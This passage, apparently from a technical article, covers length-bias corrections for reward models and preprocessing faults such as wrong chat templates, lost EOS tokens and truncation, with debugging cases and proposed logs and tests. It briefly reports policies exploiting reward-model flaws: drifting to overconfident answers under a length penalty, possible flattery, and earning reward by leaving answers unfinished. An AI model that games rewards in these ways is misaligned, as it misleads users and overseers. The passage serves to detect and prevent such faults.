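- Huang, Qiu and colleagues also measured how much a model's win rate changes when it receives instructions to be detailed or concise, and counted a smaller change as better. Hu and colleagues found that people do prefer detailed answers, so a reward model that is indifferent may simply be wrong.

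Ordinary win rates are better evidence here, because a judge such as GPT-4 favours long answers and would tend to give lower ratings to answers that had lost detail. In the DPO tests of Zhao and colleagues, bias fitting shortened the Qwen policy's average answer from 254 to 174 tokens, while its ordinary win rate rose from 61.7% to 67.3%. For Gemma, the average length fell from 267 to 189 tokens and the win rate rose from 59.8% to 61.6%. These results, along with the nearly unchanged win rates of Park and colleagues, suggest that much of the removed text had little value, at least in general conversation.

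A 2026 experiment on a current reward model gives reason for caution. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with a Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, and repeated each setting four times. Between no penalty and the largest one, the results changed as follows:

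| Measure | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Correct answers to open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |
| Average confidence the policy stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at the level of the untrained policy, so the penalty caused the decline. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution: once longer answers no longer raise the reward, training pushes the policy towards another feature that the reward model scores too highly. Here that feature was confidence, probably because expressions of doubt add words and reward models tend to score them low. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. The tests of ODIN's policies included MMLU and the multiple-choice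 version of TruthfulQA, so they might well have missed such a loss.

Flattery is another possible substitute for length. Eight language models gave 14,375 answers to people who asked whether their own behavior had been bad, and the answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In the GRPO experiment, however, Lamparth and colleagues found no significant change in flattery. They also reviewed 30 published corrections and concluded that none of the reports gave enough information to show that the correction had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere.

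Developers can estimate how much of the length effect to keep by writing pairs of answers in which the longer one adds only filler to the shorter one. If scores rise by 0.12 per 100 tokens of filler and by 0.20 per 100 tokens among ordinary answers, they can subtract 60% of the calibration curve. Huang, Qiu and colleagues found that multiplying the curve by a constant adjusts its effect smoothly. The filler has to read naturally, because a reward model may penalise plain repetition while still rewarding ordinary padding.

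### Choosing a correction

No study compares all the methods on the same data, so the choice depends mainly on what developers find once the processing is correct:

| Finding | Suitable correction | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers score higher overall but not within prompts | None | A correction would create a bias |
| Scores rise steadily with length within prompts | Small penalty, scaled to the model's scores | Removes credit for detail |
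| Scores rise and then level off | Calibration within prompts, or bias fitting if retraining is possible | Both assume that quality does not rise with length |
| The reward model ignores requests for a certain length | Response-conditioned pairs | May not change scores for ordinary prompts |
| A DPO policy's answers keep growing | Length term, with $\alpha$ chosen on the policy's own answers | A straight line may not fit |
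| The reward model favours short answers | Calibration within prompts, separately for each type of task | Can reward padding |

If a reward model favours short answers, as the newer models in Fein and colleagues' study did on mathematics, a length penalty makes the bias worse. ODIN's standard loss also works poorly here, because it trains the length output to rise with length. Calibration can correct bias in either direction. When reward falls with length, subtracting the calibration curve raises the scores of long answers. Bias fitting can also correct either bias, because it ignores the sign of the correlation.

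The correction then has to be task-specific, since three of those models slightly favoured longer answers on general prompts. A single curve for general and mathematical prompts would mostly reflect whichever type had more answers in the sample. If most answers were to general prompts, the correction would lower the scores of long mathematical solutions that the model already scored too low.

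## Logging every transformation and testing for asymmetry

A wrong template, a lost EOS token or a truncated answer rarely causes an error message. If developers notice such a fault at all, it is usually because a result changes for no apparent reason. To identify the cause, they have to look at the tokens that reached the model.

### A debugging case from RewardBench

RewardBench's command-line tool runs a reward model on any preference dataset and reports how often the model scores the preferred answer higher. A user ran the published Beaver cost model on UltraFeedback, changing only the batch size, the number of inputs the model processes together. According to Interconnects, accuracy was 0.429 with a batch size of 1, 0.476 with 2 and 0.480 with 3. Batch size should not affect accuracy, so the developers dropped their other work to find the cause.

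In the first test, a single batch held five copies of one input. A GPT-NeoX model gave every copy a score of −1.11. A DeBERTa model scored the copies −1.98, −2.71, −2.59, −2.74 and −2.57, although their tokens were identical. Interconnects attributes the differences to Hugging Face's DeBERTa code, which does not support batches properly and gives no warning. Gaps this large can make the ranking of two similar answers depend on their places in the batch.

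The developers also printed the token IDs that several tokenisers produced. One printout came from a Mistral-based reward model by RLHFlow, whose tokeniser uses ID 1 for the BOS token and ID 2 for both EOS and padding:

| Input | First three IDs | Last three IDs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 873, 28723, 2 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 23798, 28723, 2 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 733 | 21824, 5020, 970 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 733 | 272, 10725, 473 |
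| 5 | 2, 2, 2 | 22447, 28723, 2 |

Inputs 1, 2 and 5 start with padding and end with an EOS token. Inputs 3 and 4 were too long, so the tokeniser cut off their ends and left an ordinary word in the last position. The developers had switched on the setting that adds an EOS token, but the tokeniser did not restore the token after the cut. Inputs 3 and 4 also begin with two BOS tokens, which the post does not mention.

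This fault can't explain the user's results, because it affected a different model, and Interconnects presents it as potentially unrelated. But nobody would have found it by reading the settings, according to which every input had an EOS token.

The user had also run the Beaver model on raw text, without its chat template. The model's page, PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Cost Model*, has an example input that begins with "BEGINNING OF CONVERSATION: USER:", and a copy of RewardBench's instructions on Ecosyste.ms selects a template named `pku-align` for it. The developers ran the model on 985 pairs with each format:

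| Format | Batch size | Accuracy | Mean score, preferred | Mean score, rejected | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct template | 1 | 45.2% | 3.61 | 3.77 | −0.16 |
| Correct template | 20 | 46.1% | 3.61 | 3.76 | −0.15 |
| Wrong template | 1 | 46.6% | 2.68 | 2.77 | −0.09 |
| Wrong template | 20 | 46.5% | 2.67 | 2.76 | −0.09 |

The wrong template nearly halved the mean margin but changed accuracy by no more than two percentage points at any batch size. Changing the batch size alone could move accuracy by about one point, so a developer who looked only at accuracy might have dismissed the difference as noise. The difference was much clearer in the mean scores, which fell by 0.93 and 1.00 with the wrong template but changed by about 0.01 at most with batch size. If only one branch had had the wrong template, its answer's score would have fallen by about six times the mean margin.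 The post is unclear about whether the runs with the wrong template also lacked two other fixes, described below, so the template may not account for the whole difference.

The higher accuracy with the wrong template is not an improvement, because the Beaver model scores harmfulness, and more harmful answers should get higher scores. On the model's page, a friendly greeting scores −10.75. An accuracy of 45.2% therefore means that the preferred answer got the higher harmfulness score in 45.2% of pairs. A value slightly below 50% is reasonable if people tend to prefer harmless answers.

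The developers switched to left padding and turned off truncation. Turning off truncation keeps the EOS token as long as the model can accept the whole input. Interconnects reports less variation after these changes. Without them, and with the wrong template, accuracy was 43.1% at a batch size of 1 and 47.7% at a batch size of 5, a net difference of 45 pairs, although the mean margin was −0.09 in both cases.

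Interconnects attributes the remaining variation to small numerical differences in the models' calculations and concludes that an error of 1–3% is unavoidable for most accuracy results. It also suggests that models with larger margins should be less sensitive to this noise, but its figures don't support that. Between batch sizes of 1 and 20, accuracy rose by 1.1 points for a strong model with a mean margin of 2.64, by 1.0 for an OpenAssistant model with a mean margin of 0.82, and by 0.9 for the Beaver model.

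The effect also occurs outside reward models. *s1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason at length, reports that test scores depended on the batch size and on how the software split the model across processors, even with fixed random seeds. The researchers generally ran their final tests at full numerical precision to reduce the problem.

### Why ordinary checks miss these faults

Held-out pairs processed by the same code contain the same fault, so a model that relies on the fault will do well on them too. In the first section's truncation example, the shortcut would add about three points to both training and held-out accuracy.

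The fault won't show up in the raw dataset either. The tokeniser shortened inputs 3 and 4 after loading them, so a search for unfinished sentences in the stored answers would not have flagged them.

A processing fault can improve training metrics. According to a copy of TRL's documentation on Mintlify, the reward trainer logs accuracy, loss, the average margin, and the mean, lowest and highest scores. Any feature that helps predict the label improves the first three, including one introduced by a processing fault. None of the metrics counts truncated branches, missing EOS tokens or dropped pairs.

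An update may also change how a previously correct pipeline behaves. In version 0.8.6 of TRL, developers tokenised both branches themselves and passed the token IDs to the reward trainer, which had no default length limit. A later change, listed in a copy of the changelog at Safety CLI, moved tokenisation into the trainer, which now also drops over-long pairs by default. A log written by the developer's own code before training would miss these steps.

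Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) acknowledges that other projects had built directly on TRL, so a renamed argument or changed default became "someone else's incident". Since version 1.0, released in March 2026, TRL's version numbers have shown whether an update to its stable parts, including reward modelling, can break existing code. This makes updates safer, but TRL continues to change, and Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* already refers to version 1.12.0. Chat templates and tokenisers usually come with the model, so they can change even if the developer never updates TRL.

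### Objections to keeping a log

Configuration files don't contain all the necessary information, because they record only what the software was supposed to do. The Mistral tokeniser was set to add an EOS token, but two of the five inputs didn't have one. The effect of a setting also depends on the data, since a limit of 1,024 tokens might affect no pairs in one dataset and 15% in another.

Developers should log changes during the original run because the log can reveal faults that nobody suspected and lets them check whether a later rerun produces the same tokens. Without a log, they can still rerun the processing and count the changes if they have the raw data, the configuration and the exact software versions. That may be enough for a small project, but someone has to suspect a fault first, and nobody can confirm that the tokens match those from the original run.

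Storage is a minor cost. A record of twelve numbers, each taking 8 bytes, occupies 96 bytes per branch. The Skywork preference collection has about 80,000 pairs, according to Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *REWARDBENCH 2*, so its records would take up

$$80{,}000 \times 2 \times 12 \times 8 = 15{,}360{,}000 \text{ bytes},$$

or about 15 MB. For the 270,000 pairs of the Tulu collection, which they also used, the total is 52 MB. Even storing every token ID is affordable. At 4 bytes per token and an average of 600 tokens per branch, the Skywork collection would need 384 MB, while a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 GB at 2 bytes per parameter.

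Preference data often contains real conversations, and a log of token IDs can expose them because the IDs can be turned back into text. Counts and positions contain no text. A hash is a short number computed from the tokens, and equal inputs give equal hashes. Logging hashes is safer than logging the tokens themselves, but it doesn't make the data anonymous. If an answer was "Yes" or "No", anyone with the log could hash both words and see which result matches. A keyed hash prevents this by including a secret number in the calculation. Developers should store the key separately, restrict access to the log as they do for the dataset, and delete a pair's records when they delete the pair.

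### The processing record

A processing record describes one branch after every processing step except padding. The example below uses the over-long pair from the section on truncation, right-truncated at 1,024 tokens. The identifiers and hashes are invented.

| Field | Preferred branch | Rejected branch |
|---|---|---|
| Pair and branch | 4817, preferred | 4817, rejected |
| Library and template versions | Entry 3 | Entry 3 |
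| Prompt tokens before cutting | 700 | 700 |
| Answer tokens before cutting | 500 | 250 |
| Total tokens after cutting | 1,024 | 950 |
| Tokens cut from the prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Tokens cut from the answer | 176 | 0 |
| Side cut | Right | None |
| Final token | 3446, an ordinary word | 2, EOS |
| Scoring position | 1,024 | 950 |
| Reason for dropping | None | None |
| Hash of the last eight tokens | 5be1 90c7 | c07a 4d12 |

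Software can store each of these fields as a number. Thousands of branches share the same versions, so each record refers to an entry in a separate list. That entry contains the versions of TRL and Transformers, the tokeniser's revision, a hash of the chat template's text, the length limit, and the IDs of the padding and EOS tokens. If the two branches of a pair refer to different entries, they were wrongly processed with different versions or settings.

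The software should count tokens after applying the template and adding the EOS token. The prompt counts for the two branches should then be equal, and will differ if a system message, a BOS token or the whole template is missing from one branch. In each branch, the prompt and answer counts minus the truncated tokens should equal the final length. For the preferred branch, 700 + 500 − 0 − 176 = 1,024. A different total would mean that some step had added or removed tokens without recording it.

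The log has to record the final token and the number of tokens cut from the answer in separate fields. If a loader overwrites the last token with EOS after truncation, the answer appears to end normally, and only the count (176, for example) shows that it was cut.

The scoring position has to come from the model's code, because a position the loader calculated from the number of tokens would miss any error in the model's own calculation. The scoring position, counted from the first non-padding token, should equal the total token count after truncation. In the two-turn conversation from the section on EOS tokens, where one token served as both EOS and padding, the record would contain a total of 20 and a scoring position of 10.

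Dropped pairs need records too. Without them, nobody could tell later that a length filter had removed, say, 40% of the programming pairs. Each record should state which branch exceeded the limit, or that both did. Interconnects warns that one widely used function for distributing data among processors can add or remove examples. If every branch has a record, comparing the number of records with the number of stored pairs would reveal this.

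Developers can use the hash to compare two software versions without storing text. After an update, they can process the same 1,000 pairs again and list the branches whose hashes have changed. Eight tokens are enough to detect an added newline, a second EOS token or a different truncation point. Detecting a change earlier in the input, such as a new date in the system message, would require another hash of the whole branch.

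### Four tests and when to stop

The first three tests in this table don't need a trained model, so they can run before training. The thresholds are suggestions, because no published experiment has established how much asymmetry a reward model can tolerate.

| Test | Result that should stop training |
|---|---|
| Exchange the two answers in each pair and process them again | Any answer gets different tokens |
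| Compare how often each change affects preferred and rejected branches | The split is more than three standard deviations from half, with at least 52.5% on one side |
| Predict the label from processing features alone | Held-out accuracy is more than three standard deviations above 50% |
| Score altered answers after a short trial run | Scores rise when the EOS token or either end of the input is missing, or accuracy is higher with a different template |

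Swapping the preferred and rejected answers shows whether the code depends on the label. If the code treats both branches alike, an answer gets the same tokens whether it is marked as preferred or rejected. Even one difference is reason to stop, because no legitimate processing step should use the label. The test misses faults in how the dataset stores answers. If preferred answers are stored as lists of messages and rejected answers as plain strings, each answer keeps its format after the swap, so its tokens stay the same.

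### Comparing rates by branch

The second test counts only pairs in which a change affected exactly one branch, since a change that affects both, or neither, says nothing about which side it favours. In the first section's example, 1,500 of 10,000 pairs had exactly one truncated branch, and the truncated branch contained the preferred answer in 1,050 of them. If truncation were unrelated to the label, each pair would be like a coin toss. The expected number is then $1500 \times 0.5 = 750$, with a standard deviation of

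$$\sqrt{1500 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 19.4.$$

The observed number is 300 above the expected one, about 15.5 standard deviations. Even a difference of 100 would almost never occur by chance. Under the three-deviation rule, training should stop if the number falls outside 692 to 808.

The code may treat the two branches differently, or annotators may have preferred long answers, which exceed the limit more often. Swapping the answers between the branches shows which explanation is right. If the length limit alone is responsible, the same answers remain truncated, so the count for the branch marked as preferred falls from 1,050 to 450. If the count stays at 1,050, the code is truncating that branch because of its label. Training should stop in either case, because a reward model trained on these pairs could learn a bonus for truncated answers, as calculated in the first section.

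The minimum of 52.5% prevents false alarms in large datasets. With 100,000 affected pairs, a split of 50.5% to 49.5% is more than three standard deviations from an even split, but the bonus it implies, $\log(0.505/0.495)$, is only 0.02. At 52.5%, the implied bonus is 0.10.

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), a paper on testing language models, offers a different threshold. It multiplies the share of truncated answers by the difference in pass rate between truncated and complete answers, and flags any product with an absolute value of 0.04 or more. For one reasoning model on one set of tasks, 48.5% of answers were truncated, and these passed 45 percentage points less often than complete answers, which gives about 0.22. Another model had a 40-point gap on a different set, but only 2.1% of its answers were truncated, so its product was below 0.01.

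This works well for estimating how much truncation could distort an average test score, but it is less suitable for training data. For the 1,500 pairs, the corresponding product is the share affected times the imbalance, $0.15 \times (0.7 - 0.3) = 0.06$, which would be flagged. With only 100 such pairs, 70 of them with a truncated preferred answer, the product would be 0.004, but the best weight for the feature would be the same because the proportions are unchanged. The three-deviation rule catches this case, since 70 is four standard deviations above 50.

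### Predicting the label from processing alone

Counting each type of change separately across the whole dataset can miss faults that cancel out. Suppose the preferred branch lacks its EOS token in 1,000 programming pairs, and the rejected branch lacks it in 1,000 chat pairs. The totals are equal, as expected by chance. But a reward model can distinguish programming prompts from chat prompts, so it can learn to score a response with a missing EOS token higher in programming and lower in chat.

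A small classifier can find such combinations. For each pair, the developer puts the two answers in random order and gives the classifier their processing features: the final token, the number of tokens cut, the side cut, and the distance between the scoring position and the end. The classifier also gets the prompt length, which is the same for both answers but helps distinguish types of task. It then predicts which answer annotators preferred. A decision tree is a good choice because it can apply different rules to long and short prompts.

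If programming prompts are usually longer, the tree could be right in nearly all of the 2,000 faulty pairs. If the dataset has 8,000 other pairs, all processed equally, the tree would be right in half of those, for an overall accuracy of up to 60%. The classifier has to be tested on pairs it wasn't trained on, so developers can split the data into five parts and predict each part with a classifier trained on the other four. For 10,000 predictions, the standard deviation by chance is 0.5 percentage points, so developers should stop training if accuracy is above 51.5%, which is three standard deviations above 50%. The truncation in the earlier example would give an accuracy of 53%.

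The classifier must not receive the branch names or any other identifier that could reveal the label. It also shouldn't receive the answers' full lengths, because annotators saw the full answers and may have had good reasons to prefer the longer one. The number of tokens cut still contains some information about length, so if the result is positive, the affected pairs need closer inspection. Adding length as a control wouldn't solve this, because prompt length, answer length and the limit together determine whether an answer is truncated.

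An accuracy near 100% almost certainly means the code or the stored format differs between the branches. An accuracy slightly above the threshold more likely comes from a length limit or from differences in the source models' typical outputs.

### Scoring altered answers

The last test needs a reward model, but one from a short trial run is enough. The developer takes about 1,000 held-out pairs in which both branches fit within the limit and scores each answer several times: unchanged, without its EOS token, with a different template, without the end of the answer, and without the start of the prompt. Scoring the unchanged answers at two batch sizes shows how much scores vary by chance. In the RewardBench case, mean scores varied by about 0.01.

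Removing the end of an answer should normally lower its score because it removes content, but this loss can hide a bonus for broken endings. If the missing conclusion lowers the score by 1.0 and the model adds 0.85 for a truncated answer, the score still falls by 0.15 and nothing looks wrong. A better test compares two cuts a few words apart, one at the end of a sentence and one in the middle of the next. The second version has slightly more text but ends abruptly. If it scores clearly higher on average, the model probably rewards the broken ending. Both versions should have the same final token, or the test would mix the effect of the cut with that of the EOS token.

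A higher score without the EOS token is a reason to stop, because the policy could earn it by never finishing its answers. It doesn't prove that the training data was faulty, since even a correctly trained model's scores at ordinary words are undefined.

Template changes are harder to interpret because they can shift every score in the same direction. The Beaver model's scores fell by about 1 with the wrong template, which reveals little about how well it was trained. Accuracy is more useful, provided that the test pairs measure what the model was trained to judge. A reward model should be most accurate with the template it was trained on. If it ranks clearly more pairs correctly on raw text, the training code probably left the template out.

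The same records are useful during policy training. If 99.9% of the reward model's training branches ended in an EOS token but only 80% of the policy's answers do, the reward model is scoring a fifth of the answers at a non-EOS token, which it rarely did in training. A developer who logs the final tokens can see this within the first few batches.

### What published releases record

No published standard appears to require a record of how each branch was processed. The closest lists of what to record come from work on reproducing a model's output. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends recording the model and tokeniser revisions, the name and version of the software that runs the model, the numerical precision and the way inputs are batched. *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of how well models reason about individual characters, promises a file for every run with the graphics processor,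 software version, numerical compression, running time and memory use. Both lists describe the system as a whole and would help explain the differences between batch sizes in the RewardBench case, but neither includes the final token, the scoring position or the number of tokens cut.

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed training runs, goes further in labeling every number with the strength of the evidence and the location of the run's records. It also has whole chapters on those records and on pinning software versions. However, it mainly covers reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers, not reward models that learn from preferences.

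Some recent papers report how often answers are truncated, and even this simple count is useful. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examines how researchers decide which problems are too hard for a model to learn from. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, 9.61% of answers were truncated, and the software could not find a final result in 9.77%. With 5,120 tokens, the figures fell to 3.20% and 3.29%. Almost all of the failures at the lower limit were therefore caused by truncation, not by a fault in the answer-checking program. But truncation does not seem to explain which problems were classified as hard, since that set changed no more between the two limits than between two runs with the same limit.

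Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) released the text and score of every input with *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, the paper that introduced RewardBench. Anyone can use these to check a ranking, but the text alone doesn't show which tokens the model read or which token position the score came from.

Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models for the second version of the benchmark. Their account of the training gives the base models, preference data, learning rates and number of passes through the data, but not truncation rates, the template or the final token for either branch.

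That information could matter for one of Malik and colleagues' main results. They used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO and found that it improved much less when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy. They used only reward models with the policy's tokeniser, because different tokenisers would have been complicated to handle. But two models can share a tokeniser and still use different chat templates, and the description of the experiment does not specify which template the software used to score the answers. Malik and colleagues may well be right that the difference between base models is the cause, but a processing record for the policy's answers would let readers rule out a template mismatch.
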